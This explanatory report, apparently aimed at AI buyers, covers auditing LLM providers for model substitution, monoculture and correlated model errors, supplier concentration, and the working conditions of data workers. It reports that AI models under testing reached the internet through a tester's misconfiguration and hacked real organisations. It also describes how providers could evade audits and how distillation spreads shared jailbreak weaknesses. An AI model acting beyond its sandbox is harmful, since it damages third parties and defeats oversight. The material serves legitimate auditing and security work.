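The test has trouble detecting small changes. Cai and colleagues found that its power to detect quantization in smaller models stayed below 20%. Larger models were easier to check, but a provider could still avoid detection by using the substitute for only some answers. When a fifth of the answers came from the substitute, the test did no better than chance. The test can also raise false alarms, because running the same model on different software can make the outputs differ enough to look like a substitution.

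A provider might also recognise the test. The standard prompts are fragments of Wikipedia in several languages, which look nothing like insurance claims, so a dishonest provider could send only those prompts to the genuine model. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) tried to solve this problem with ordinary prompts, each of which the auditor sends to the service only once.

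For each prompt, the auditor also generates many answers, typically 100, with a local copy of the model. The auditor then scores every answer by how unlikely it is under the local model. At each step, the model ranks all possible next tokens from most to least probable, starting at rank 1. The score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the answer's tokens, so an answer whose tokens had ranks 1, 1, 3 and 1 would score (0 + 0 + 1.10 + 0) / 4 ≈ 0.27.

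Next, the auditor finds where the service's answer falls among the local ones. If it scores higher than 62 of the 100, its position r is 0.62. (The test breaks ties at random.) When the service runs the same model, its answer is just one more draw from the same source, so each position is equally likely. Over many prompts the positions should spread evenly between 0 and 1. The auditor sorts the n positions from smallest to largest and measures their departure from an even spread with the Cramér–von Mises statistic:

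ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ ((2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎)²

Here r₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest position, and (2i − 1)/(2n) is where it would be if the positions were evenly spread. A large ω² gives a small p-value. In a later experiment with a heavily quantized model, 59% of the positions were above 0.9, compared with about 10% expected from an honest service.

In trials by Zhu and colleagues, this test detected substitutions more reliably than the discrepancy test with the same number of paid queries. But it needs the model's weights, so it works only for open models. For a closed model such as Claude, an auditor has to use the developer's own service as the reference. The auditor can then check a gateway that resells Claude, but can check Anthropic itself only by comparing its answers with old ones the auditor has kept.

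### Fingerprints and the "shadow" resellers

Fingerprinting looks for the known model that a service's answers most resemble. LLMmap, a widely used tool, sends the service eight carefully chosen queries and converts the answers into a list of numbers. It then compares this list with stored lists from known models and reports the model with the closest match. The auditor doesn't need the model's weights, but the tool can only identify models already in its collection.

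Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, used it to examine "shadow APIs". These are unofficial resellers that offer closed models, often in countries where the developers don't sell them, without documenting where their access comes from. The researchers found 17 such services in the code behind 187 academic papers. They chose three popular, reachable services with a broad range and tested eight OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek models at each, for 24 combinations of model and reseller. They ran the same tests on the official services for comparison.

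Of the 24 endpoints, 11 (45.83%) failed the fingerprint check because the nearest match was a different model. Another three (12.50%) matched the right model, but at more than 1.25 times the distance of the official service. Two resellers' "GPT-5" most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model. Two sold DeepSeek's reasoning model but apparently served its ordinary chat model.

To measure the tool's error rate, the researchers also tried it on six services of their own, three honest and three that substituted models. It wrongly flagged the honest services in 3% of decisions and missed 5% of the substitutions. At that rate, it would wrongly flag fewer than one of 24 honest endpoints on average, far fewer than 11. But cheating to save money may not explain all 11 failures. Four matched a larger or newer relative of the advertised model, such as GPT-4o in place of GPT-4o-mini. A reseller may have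 replaced an old model with its successor, or the tool may have confused close relatives.

Gemini 2.5 Flash is perhaps the most worrying case for a buyer. Fingerprinting identified the right model at all three resellers, although one reseller's version was unusually far from the official one. Yet accuracy on questions from the US medical licensing exam was 84% at the official service and about 37% at every reseller. Zhang and colleagues could not establish the cause, which might be a different setting or a limit on how long the model could reason. Either way, an insurer that wanted to use the model to read hospital letters would have reason to worry.

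These figures cover three unofficial resellers, so they don't show how often official services or openly documented gateways substitute models. Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) looked at a broader part of the market in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*. They put 55 questions, five times each, to models at ten unnamed commercial gateways. A program trained on answers from the official services then classified each answer as coming from the claimed model or not. It identified 97% of official GPT-5 answers as GPT-5. At the gateways, the share ranged from 97% down to 13%.

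Lin and colleagues also held 25-turn conversations in which the model had to remember a name and a preference. Through the official service, GPT-4o passed the check at turn 24 in all five trials, while the model served by one gateway passed in only one. The gateway might have served a weaker model or dropped the early part of the conversation to save money. The insurer has already had text dropped, when the last page of a hospital letter never reached the model. Lin and colleagues describe their results as a snapshot, and they could not see inside any gateway.

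### When an honest vendor changes a setting

A vendor can change a service's answers a great deal without changing the model. In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the product. The company had lowered the default amount of reasoning, introduced a bug that discarded the agent's earlier reasoning, and added an instruction to keep answers short. The instruction alone lowered the score on one test by 3%. Users were right that the service had changed, but the underlying models and the API were unaffected.

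*CertClaim* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, November 2026) shows that existing tests very often wrongly flag honest services. The tests compare a service with the advertised model in one reference configuration, usually the default. The researchers ran an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, in nine configurations that an honest provider might well use, such as with a different system prompt or in a published version with more compact weights. All six methods they tried wrongly flagged the service in at least one configuration. When reasoning was switched off, both the discrepancy test and the rank-based test flagged it every time.

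More testing makes false accusations more common. When the researchers compared their own measurements with the default configuration only, the rate rose from 23.7% to 37.0% as they went from one batch of tasks to four, averaged over six settings with open models. An honest service with a different system prompt does differ from the reference. A larger sample makes that difference easier to detect, so the test is more likely to conclude wrongly that the model is different. Similarly, if a coin lands heads 52% of the time, a hundred tosses will rarely show that it is biased, but ten thousand almost certainly will.

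If the auditor tolerates larger differences, more real substitutes go undetected. Switching reasoning off changed the agent's default behaviour more than some substitutes did, including a version of the model with its weights compressed to four bits. A tolerance wide enough to accept every legitimate configuration caught only 26% of substitutes.

CertClaim's remedy is to write the permitted configurations into the claim. The vendor then claims "this is model M in one of these configurations" instead of just "this is model M". The test was designed for coding agents and has four steps.

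1. The auditor lists the configurations, using public information such as the developer's recommended settings.
2. The auditor runs batches of coding tasks through the genuine model in each configuration. A batch has three tasks in two versions each. In one pair, for example, a command fails at first in one version, which shows how the agent recovers.
3. The auditor gives the service fresh tasks of the same kind and records many types of evidence, including the order in which the agent works, how much it writes, and its answers to separate questions like those in the rank-based test.
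4. For each configuration g, the auditor combines all the evidence into a single p-value, p(g), and rejects the claim only if every one of them is at or below the limit: max p(g) ≤ 0.05.

Suppose an auditor tests three configurations and gets p-values of 0.001, 0.30 and 0.004. The vendor passes because the evidence is consistent enough with the second configuration, whose p-value is above 0.05. An honest vendor fails at most 5% of the time, because it must be using one of the listed configurations, and the p-value for that one is 0.05 or less at most 5% of the time. The auditor doesn't need to know which configuration the vendor is using, and collecting more evidence doesn't raise this error rate.

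Combining the evidence within each configuration, as CertClaim does, matters when a vendor is trying to disguise a substitute model. A four-bit copy might work like the genuine model with reasoning off but choose words like the genuine model with reasoning on. If a test compared each kind of evidence with whichever configuration matched it best, the copy might pass. In the experiments, that weaker test caught 67% of such disguised copies of Qwen3.5-27B, while CertClaim caught all of them.

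Lu and colleagues tested claims about eight models, three open and five closed, in 18 settings. CertClaim's false accusation rate was statistically compatible with the 5% limit in every setting, although the observed rate reached 7.1% in one. At a threshold that accused 1% of honest services, CertClaim detected 97% of substitutes on average, compared with 64% for the best older method. CertClaim did worst with blends that mixed the claimed model's weights with a small share of its predecessor's. Lu and colleagues prove that no test with controlled false accusations can reliably detect a substitute that behaves almost exactly like a permitted configuration. A longer list of permitted configurations therefore protects honest vendors better, but it also lets dishonest vendors use more substitutes that the test can't reliably detect.

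The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- The list has to be complete. An honest vendor with an unlisted system prompt has no protection.
- The vendor must keep to one configuration throughout an audit. A routing fault like Anthropic's in August 2025 would break this rule, and the test might report a substitution where there was only a mistake.
- The reference has to be genuine. For the closed models, the researchers reached both the reference and the substitutes through a commercial gateway and relied on its labels. They acknowledge that only the gateway's own records could confirm exactly which version had answered.
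- To catch a cheat, the test must also look like normal use. A simple program that had seen ten earlier audits recognised at least 99.6% of those built from artificial tasks, but at most 1.1% of those built from real software problems. If a provider recognised half of the separate questions and sent them to the genuine model, detection of the four-bit copy fell to 15%.

Mixing defeats the discrepancy test, but CertClaim detected it fairly well. When a provider sent a quarter of its traffic to a substitute, a single batch detected this in 71% to 100% of audits, depending on the model. Nobody has yet shown that the method works for services other than coding agents. An auditor of the claims service would need new tasks and new reference runs for every configuration.

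### Twelve audits a year

A 5% error rate applies to one audit. If the software firm tests an honest vendor every month, and the audits are independent, the probability of getting through the year without a false accusation is 0.95¹² ≈ 0.54. The probability of at least one is

1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 0.46

A firm that audits its vendor monthly, rejects at p-values of 5% or less, and cancels after a single failed audit has a 46% chance of dropping an honest vendor within a year. Rejecting only at p-values of about 0.4% or less, which is 5% divided by twelve, lowers that chance to about 5%, but it also makes each audit more likely to miss a real substitution.

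Lu and colleagues offer a way to combine evidence from repeated audits. The auditor keeps a running total, which starts at 1, and after each audit multiplies it by κ × p^(κ−1), where p is the audit's p-value and κ is a number between 0 and 1 fixed beforehand. With κ = 0.5, the factor is 0.5/√p. The auditor rejects the vendor's claim when the total reaches 1/0.05 = 20. A p-value of 1% in the first audit raises the total to 5, and another in the second raises it to 25, which is enough to reject the claim. A p-value of 50% multiplies the total by about 0.7, so unremarkable audits gradually offset an isolated low p-value. The risk of ever accusing an honest vendor stays at or below 5%, however long the audits continue. Each audit must use fresh tasks and its own reference data, which adds to the cost.

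### Proof that needs the vendor's help

The main advantage of black-box tests like these is that they need no cooperation from the vendor. The alternatives can give stronger evidence but require the vendor to take part.

| Approach | What the auditor needs | What the vendor must do | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box test | Genuine answers for comparison, and many queries | Nothing | Near-identical substitutes, and cheating outside the test |
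| Attested hardware | Trusted fingerprints of the expected software and weights | Use suitable chips and let others inspect the serving software | Whether the software works properly |
| Verifiable inference with a shared seed | The weights, and computing power to repeat the work | Use a random seed that the auditor knows | Answers that nobody rechecks |
| Auditor-held secret | Advance access to each model, and a well-guarded key | Run the auditor's addition to the model | Which model wrote the answer itself |

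Attested hardware runs the model in a protected part of a chip that even the provider's staff cannot alter. The chip calculates a short fingerprint, or hash, of the software and weights loaded there, and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built in. The customer compares the hash with the one it expects for the advertised model. Cai and colleagues consider this the most robust defence against substitution, though the customer has to trust the chip's manufacturer. They measured the slowdown with a small Llama model on one Nvidia chip. The protected system produced 15% fewer tokens per second with a single request and 3% fewer with 64 requests at a time. The wait for the first token was 9% to 16% longer.

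A valid signature shows which software ran, but faulty software gets a valid signature too, so attestation alone would not have revealed Anthropic's bugs. The insurer would also need a way to see the signature, because if the gateway checks it and only reports the result, the insurer still has to trust the gateway.

Verifiable inference lets somebody check afterwards that particular weights produced a particular answer. One approach relies on the seed, the starting number that determines a computer's "random" choices. An auditor with the same weights and seed can repeat the calculation and should get nearly the same tokens, apart from small rounding differences between machines. *DiFR* (2025) contrasts this with the discrepancy and rank-based tests, which only check whether answers fit the model's general pattern. Knowing the seed allows a much closer check of each answer. For closed models,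 a vendor could in principle use a zero-knowledge proof, which verifies a calculation without revealing the weights. Cai and colleagues note that such proofs still require a lot of extra computing for large models.

An auditor can also hide a signal in the model's output. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, propose a system called SUMMARK for services that show users a short summary of the model's reasoning. The auditor gives each model its own secret list of words and trains a small add-on that makes the model use those words slightly more often in its summaries. Later, the auditor counts the listed words in a published summary and checks whether the total fits the claimed model. The check needs no access to the vendor's systems, but the vendor must have agreed to run the add-on and must not learn the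 list. SUMMARK doesn't count quantization as a change of model. It also tests only the summary, so a provider that produces summaries and answers separately could use the genuine model for the summary and a cheaper one for the answer.

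## What happens when many organisations depend on the same model or supplier?

An insurer that has confirmed which model reads its claims still doesn't know who else depends on that model. If a rival uses it too, a doctored garage invoice that fools one company will probably fool the other. If both companies' vendors rent computers from the same cloud, one outage can stop claims processing at both. Researchers call this shared dependence a monoculture, after the farming practice of planting a single crop, where a disease that kills one plant can kill them all. The term also covers organisations that use different models that fail in the same way.

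### A map of who supplies whom

Cen and colleagues used public documents to map the links between organisations in AI. They started with 36 developers of general-purpose models, including OpenAI, Alibaba and Mistral. For every month from November 2022 to October 2026, their program searched Google for each developer's name together with words such as "partnership", "acquisition" and "licensing". The searches found more than 13,000 documents, mostly news articles, press releases and company posts. They ran a language model on each document twice to record which organisations were linked, how, and in which direction.

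The search found about 9,700 organisations. Removing those that appeared in fewer than three records left 4,520 actors and 37,472 links. The researchers checked 50 of the recorded relationships by hand. Forty-five were correct, one had the wrong status, and they could not check the sources for the other four.

Google had the most connections (1,345), followed by the chip designer Nvidia (1,163), Microsoft (1,031), OpenAI (981) and Anthropic (771). The same five companies led when the researchers counted only the supply of goods and services.

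To measure concentration, they took the 3,677 companies with established ties to other companies. The best-connected tenth, about 370 companies, had 80% of the "relationship strength", which here means the number of links. The researchers also calculated the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which economists use to measure how far a few firms dominate a market:

HHI = Σ sᵢ²

Here sᵢ is company i's share of all links, and 1/HHI is the number of companies with equal shares that would produce the same concentration. If four companies have 25% each, the HHI is 4 × 0.25² = 0.25, and 1/HHI is 4. If one company has 70% and the other three have 10% each, the HHI is 0.52, and 1/HHI is about 1.9.

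| Part of the network | Companies | Share of the top tenth | Equivalent number of equal companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| All links | 3,677 | 80.0% | 51 |
| Chips and computing | 740 | 85.5% | 18 |
| Models | 1,204 | 84.6% | 28 |
| Data | 559 | 71.1% | 38 |

Data is the least concentrated part, although rival laboratories sometimes hire the same data vendors. Cen and colleagues conclude that concentration is rising. The share of the top tenth has grown since late 2023, but 1/HHI has also broadly increased, which suggests that concentration is falling.

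### What a count of links can show

The researchers counted a relationship once for every month in which a document mentioned it, so these figures don't measure market share, and companies that are often in the news score higher. Documents linked Microsoft and OpenAI in 48 different months, through investment, partnership and supply, and this pair accounts for at least 134 of the 37,472 links. A press release about a small trial counts as much as an exclusive contract. Cen and colleagues think that weighting companies by revenue would probably show even more concentration.

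The researchers also warn that their starting list skews the rankings, because a program that searches for 36 companies by name will find many links to those companies. The map leaves out private deals, so it would not show our insurer's contract with its small software firm or that firm's choice of gateway.

Most importantly for security, a link doesn't show how much losing the supplier would harm the customer. A company might need an afternoon to replace one supplier and a year to replace another, but each would count as one link.

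The map is more useful for tracing how models reach customers through other companies. According to its records, IBM rents models from OpenAI when clients' applications need a larger one, Microsoft offers OpenAI's technology to its own users, and ByteDance reaches OpenAI's models through a Microsoft licence. If the insurer bought its claims service from a firm that builds on IBM and a backup from another that builds on Microsoft, both services might depend on the same model. The map can't confirm that, but the insurer can use it to decide what to ask its suppliers.

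### Sensible choices that add up badly

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) summarises the standard argument against monoculture, which Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan gave in 2021. In their example, two firms take turns to hire one candidate each. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own algorithm or with a more accurate shared one. The firms' own algorithms make mistakes independently.

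Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under some plausible assumptions, two firms that share a hiring algorithm can make worse hires on average than if both had used their own, less accurate algorithms, even though each firm does better by using the shared one whatever the other does. This is because the second firm to hire takes the next name on the same list when the ranking is shared, whereas its own ranking would add new information and might identify a good candidate whom the first firm underrated.

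Something similar could happen with insurance claims. Every insurer might sensibly pick the model with the best test results, and they would then all have the same blind spots. However, the loss in the hiring model is modest and appears only under particular conditions. It is also a loss in the quality of decisions, and the hiring model doesn't include an attacker looking for blind spots.

### Do different models make different mistakes?

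An insurer might try to avoid the problem by choosing a different model from its rivals, or by having a second model check the first. Either approach works only if the models make different mistakes.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this on three datasets in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. In the first, 349 models had answered 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a public leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. In the second, 71 models had answered 14,042 questions on Helm, a leaderboard run by Stanford. For the third, the researchers asked 20 models to rate how well the résumé fitted the job description in 1,800 pairs.

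Two accurate models will agree on most questions because both are right. The researchers therefore counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. On Helm, each question has three wrong answers, so models choosing among them at random would agree a third of the time. Pairs of models agreed 60% of the time on average. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guessing.

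Models from the same developer, or with the same basic design, agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when their developers and designs differed. This makes it harder for a buyer to find two good models that fail differently. The study predates today's far more accurate models, so the level of agreement may have changed.

Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X v3, from the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models. A customer who bought one to check the other would have caught almost none of these errors.

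The researchers also used one model to mark another's answers. The marker overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. The effect was often stronger for models from the marker's own developer.

### From 0.04% to 1.02%

A small calculation shows what correlation does to a backup. Suppose two vendors each misread 2% of claims, and the insurer is safe as long as at least one of them is right. If their failures are independent, the probability that both fail on the same claim is

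0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004, or 0.04%

Now let ρ be the correlation between the failures. It is 0 if one vendor's failure tells the insurer nothing about the other's, and 1 if they always fail together. When both vendors have the same failure rate p, the probability that both fail is

p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

With p = 0.02 and ρ = 0.5, the probability that both vendors misread a claim is 0.0004 + 0.5 × 0.0196 = 0.0102, or 1.02%. Out of 100,000 claims, both would misread the same 1,020, instead of 40 if their errors were independent. Each vendor would still report an error rate of 2%, so the insurer couldn't detect the overlap from their separate test results and would have to run the same claims through both.

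The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption. The 60% that Kim and colleagues measured is a different quantity, the chance that two models make the same mistake when both fail. It also matters, because comparing two answers can reveal a joint failure only if the wrong answers differ. If the models gave the same wrong answer in 42% of the 1,020 cases, as on the Hugging Face questions, the comparison would miss about 430 errors.

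### Hard questions or shared faults?

Models may fail together just because some questions are hard. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that any measurement of "too much" agreement depends on how much agreement the researcher expected. Garg also worked on the earlier study, and Raghavan on the 2021 argument, so they are partly criticising their own line of research.

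Suppose a tenth of hospital letters are barely legible, and two unrelated models each misread 20% of those and none of the others. Each model then has an overall error rate of 2%, and both fail on 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.4% of letters. That is ten times the 0.04% expected from independent failures, because the same letters are hard for both models to read, even though the models are unrelated.

Jo and colleagues added difficulty to the baseline with a method from educational testing. They estimated the probability that model j answers question i correctly as

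P(correct) = Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ)

where θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ is how easy the question is, aᵢ is how well it separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ converts the result into a probability. They then looked for agreement beyond what this formula predicts. On Helm, most of the excess disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative. On the Hugging Face data, some remained, and it appeared to follow who had made the models.

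The method can miss agreement when all the models it compares are similar. When the researchers included only OpenAI's models, it found almost no excess agreement, because it treated every question those models failed as hard. The similarity showed up once they added other companies' models. Helm may therefore contain little monoculture, or so much that the data can't reveal it. Jo and colleagues also prove that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any amount of agreement.

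The choice of baseline doesn't affect the insurer's losses. If both vendors misread a letter, the wrong amount goes into the database, whether the cause was bad handwriting or a shared fault. The cause does matter when the insurer chooses a remedy, because a more distantly related second model may help with a shared fault, but illegible letters probably need a person to read them.

A gap in shared training data is another possible cause. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, study when several models trained on one dataset will all fail on the same case. Suppose one letter in 10,000 describes a certain rare injury. A random training set of 10,000 letters has a 37% chance of containing no example of it:

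(1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.37

Every model trained on that set may then miss the injury, and retraining them from different random starting points won't help. If two vendors each collected their own 10,000 letters, the chance that both sets lacked the injury would be 0.37², or about 14%. Using two vendors therefore gives some protection, but only if they collected their data separately.

### Shared weaknesses against attack

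Accidental errors are not targeted, but an attacker can search for a weakness and use it again. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) measures how far a group of models shares its weaknesses. The score is the number of different attacks needed to get past the safeguards of a chosen share of the group, divided by the number of models in the group. A low score means that the group is less diverse than it looks. For a group of eight models, the score is 1/8 if a single attack defeats them all and 1 if each model needs its own attack.

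The researchers studied distillation, in which developers train one model on the outputs of another, the "teacher". They trained groups of open-weight models on text from the same teacher. In a group of eight models from five developers, the average number of attacks needed to defeat all eight fell from 5.4 to 4.1 after training on outputs from DeepSeek-R1, and to 3.8 after further training on outputs from Claude Opus. Two other groups also became easier to defeat as a whole.

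Part of the decline may have occurred because the training also made individual models somewhat weaker. But in a group of ten small models, the shared score fell by 15%, while average individual resistance fell by only 5%. A vendor that tests only its own model would see the smaller change. The study's attackers had full access to the models, so the numbers don't transfer directly to closed services. The scores are also estimates, because the smallest possible set of attacks is too hard to compute exactly.

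Organisations also share the software around their models. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, is an open standard for connecting AI assistants to other computer systems. The insurer's software firm might use it to write results into the claims database. *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026) reports that researchers at Alt Security found dozens of flaws in software built around MCP, including software from Amazon's cloud business. Suppliers had fixed the five flaws that Alt Security had made public, but many of the others were still unfixed in late November.

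The headline is a little misleading, since the researchers reported no breach of Anthropic's own systems. The flaws were in products built on the standard, which makes them harder to clear up than a fault in a single shared program that one company could repair. Dozens of flaws across many products need separate repairs, and each customer has to find out which of the products it uses.

### Which objections concern security?

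Hedden and Raghavan defend monoculture against its critics, mainly in hiring. Most of the debate is about fairness, and only some of it helps a security team.

The best-known objection to a shared hiring algorithm is that it could shut the same person out of every job. Hedden and Raghavan reply that if 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will be left without one, and sharing an algorithm changes only which ten. Kim and colleagues simulated a related case in which each of 20 firms picked a model at random and interviewed its top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms' decisions had been independent, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%. Hedden and Raghavan would answer that an interview matters little unless it changes who gets the job.

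Hedden and Raghavan's reply depends on a fixed number of jobs, where a candidate hired by one firm is unavailable to the next. A doctored invoice that deceives one insurer can be used again on any number of others. They acknowledge that their argument weakens in such settings, and give the example of film awards, where every jury could choose the same actor. They also mention in a footnote that the comparison with crop failure applies to computer security.

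Another objection concerns "gaming", in which people learn to score well without being any better, much as a fraudster does with a claim. If every firm uses the same algorithm, a method that beats it works everywhere. Hedden and Raghavan answer that someone could also concentrate on one firm among many, and that combining several algorithms into one would make gaming harder. The first reply is only partly reassuring for security, because a fraudster who beats a widely used model can go on to defraud other firms that use it.

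Combining models is more promising. Hedden and Raghavan's simulations suggest that a shared system built from many independent algorithms can choose better candidates than the same algorithms used separately. An insurer could send each claim to three models and accept an amount only if two agree. That should catch more errors, provided the models don't fail on the same claims. But it would also send the hospital letter to up to three inference providers, any of which could leak it. This would improve integrity but weaken confidentiality, a trade-off that people debating hiring have no reason to consider.

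One advantage of monoculture is that problems can be easier to fix. Hedden and Raghavan point out that discrimination may be easier to find and correct when one algorithm makes every decision. Similarly, a developer that repairs a widely used model can protect all its customers at once, provided that it learns of the fault and acts quickly. Without a central repair, fixes can be slow, as the MCP flaws show.

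They also add their own objection, perhaps the most compelling in their view, that a shared algorithm may keep choosing familiar types of candidate and never learn about others. This matters for hiring and recommendations but has little to do with leaks, corrupted outputs or lost services.

### One testing firm, four laboratories

A supplier can become a shared weakness without handling customers' data. Irregular tests the hacking abilities of AI models for the companies that develop them, using simulated networks that should have no connection to the outside world. In 2026, a faulty setup gave models access to the internet, and they broke into the systems of real organisations.

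The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported on 31 July that Anthropic blamed a "misunderstanding" with Irregular. Meta's disclosure followed within a week, and Maundrill (2026), in *Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident*, covered it on 6 August. According to a later report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Meta said that Irregular had wrongly allowed its model to reach the internet, and Anthropic traced its three cases to the same misconfiguration. OpenAI also named Irregular. (OpenAI's best-known incident of that summer, in which an agent broke into Hugging Face, had a different cause, a previously unknown vulnerability in OpenAI's test environment.)

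The laboratories had paid a specialist to run the tests, and none had made sure the environment was sealed. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* reports that Anthropic found its three cases by reviewing its own records of more than 141,000 test runs. It began that review only after OpenAI disclosed its own incident.

Outsiders had a harder time finding out who was affected. On 7 August, Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) quoted a statement from Irregular that there were no "current open issues", which did not establish whether the old fault had affected other clients. ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* noted that Irregular's website also listed Google as a customer.

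Google had been affected. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular says it told all four laboratories in late July. The laboratories then disclosed the issue separately, with Google last, in September. If our insurer had read Anthropic's announcement at the end of July and switched from Claude to Gemini as a precaution, it would have moved to a developer with the same problem and had no way of knowing for weeks.

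Each laboratory could explain its own incident, but only Irregular could see from the start that there were four. A shared supplier may have good reasons not to name its clients, such as confidentiality duties, but withholding the names can make a common fault look like a series of unrelated ones. Irregular says it has resolved the problem and is developing standards for testing models safely.

The case affects the evidence that a careful buyer uses to compare models, although the insurer's data was never at risk in these tests. If several developers use the same testing firm, an error in its methods can make all their safety results wrong in the same direction, and comparing the developers won't reveal it.

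### When everyone loses the service

A shared model can also become unavailable to all its customers at once. In 2026, Anthropic disabled a new AI model after a White House security directive, according to a PBS headline. A customer cannot prevent this kind of loss, even by paying its bills, protecting its keys and testing the model thoroughly, because the dispute or danger that causes it has nothing to do with the customer's own use.

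A supplier can also withdraw a model for commercial reasons, as DeepSeek did with V4 Pro, though it supplied a replacement automatically. An application may stop working when its model is disabled. That is easy to notice, but a silent replacement can put wrong amounts into a database for weeks.

A gateway lets the software firm switch to another provider, but the value of a backup depends on what the two providers share. Suppose each is unavailable 0.1% of the time, or almost nine hours a year. They will be down at the same time for about 30 seconds a year if their outages are independent, but for more than four hours if half of each provider's downtime comes from outages at a cloud company they both use. The gateway can also fail, which would cut the firm off from both providers.

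The right backup depends on why the model became unavailable. If a data centre fails, the insurer can use the same model from another host. If the developer withdraws a closed model from every host, the insurer needs a different model that it has already tested on its own claims. If the model has open weights, the insurer can keep a copy and continue running it after the developer stops offering it, unless a government order also applies to users.

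## Who does the hidden human work behind a model, and why do their conditions bear on security?

The insurer can change models or keep its own copy of one, but people will have shaped any model it uses. In *Ghost Work* (2019), the anthropologist Mary Gray and the computer scientist Siddharth Suri named the human work hidden behind services that seem automatic. In one of their examples, an Uber driver shaves off his beard and the app's photo check no longer recognises him. The app sends his old and new pictures to a woman in India, who decides for a small payment whether they show the same man. The driver never learns that a person was involved.

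Services like this still exist. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* cites self-checkout shops that workers in India run remotely and "autonomous" vehicles that technicians guide from hundreds of miles away. These workers also produce data for training the machines they stand in for. If a vendor ran the insurer's claims service this way, a stranger would read the hospital letter as soon as the insurer sent it. More often, data workers work on a model before it goes on sale, or check samples of its output afterwards.

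### What data workers do

Labelling means attaching the right answer to an example. A worker might mark which date in a hospital letter is the date of the injury, or outline the dent in a photograph of a car door. In ranking, a worker compares two answers to the same question and picks the better one. The developer can then train a second model to predict these choices, and adjust the main model until its answers get high scores from the second. The rankers' habits can therefore affect answers to questions they never saw.

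Other workers write the answers that a model should imitate, which takes medical knowledge if the question is about spinal injuries. Some do red-teaming, trying to provoke a model into false, biased or harmful output before the public does. Workers also review what models have written, including output from ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, according to noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers*. When the output comes from a customer's conversation, the reviewer may also read what the customer wrote.

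The news agency AFP reports that as models improve, developers need more specialised help in subjects such as mathematics and chemistry, and in less common languages. Outlier, a platform owned by the data vendor Scale AI, recruits experts in medicine, physics and economics. But Down (2026), in *Porn, dog poo and social media snaps*, found that Scale AI had also paid tens of thousands of people for tasks such as combing through Instagram accounts and transcribing the soundtracks of pornography. A worker with a PhD told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that one project recruited biologists, then gave them the same tasks as everyone else.

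Google used to encourage its raters to skip specialised material that they weren't qualified to judge, but in late 2024 it began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood. So even if a developer claims that experts trained its model, the insurer can't tell whether a doctor ever looked at the answers about injuries.

### From the laboratory to the worker

AI laboratories buy most of this work through other companies. In one common arrangement, a laboratory hires a data vendor, the vendor hires staffing firms, and the staffing firms employ the workers. In another, the vendor runs an online platform where self-employed people pick up tasks.

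AWU-CWA and TechEquity document a subcontracting chain at Google. Google hires GlobalLogic, a Hitachi subsidiary, to rate the output of its products. GlobalLogic employs some raters itself and gets others through at least seven staffing firms, including Digitive and Cynet. These firms often hire people as temporary staff without paid holidays, or as contractors without paid holidays or paid sick leave. Two people rating the same kind of answer for Google could therefore have different rights because they work for different employers.

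Suppose the gateway in our example sends the insurer's claim to Google's Gemini, and that a Digitive rater helped to train the model. Six contracts then link the insurer to the rater, through the software firm, the gateway, Google, GlobalLogic and Digitive. The insurer is a party only to the first. If GlobalLogic changed the rater's instructions, the insurer would be unlikely to find out, because the change would be well beyond the insurer's accountability horizon, a term from Cobbe and colleagues.

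Privacy International's *Humans in the AI loop* reports that workers also often don't know whom they are labelling data for, or what it is for. GlobalLogic's raters do at least know that they work on Google projects. A worker who doesn't know that a model will read injury claims has less reason to worry about a labelling guideline that confuses two injuries.

### Pay, waiting and secrecy

Much of the detailed evidence about American workers comes from a survey run between April and July 2025 by the advocacy group TechEquity and the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA), part of the Communications Workers of America. They tested the questions on union members, then shared the survey on social media and through workers' networks. They received 160 responses from people working for 28 vendors, and interviewed 15 of the respondents for about an hour each. People with a grievance are probably more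 likely to answer a union's survey, so its percentages may not hold for American data workers in general.

The median respondent earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. A quarter relied on public assistance, mostly for food or medical care. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% said that anyone paid them for this time. Someone with the median pay and hours who also waits eight unpaid hours earns

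(29 × $15) / (29 + 8) ≈ $11.76

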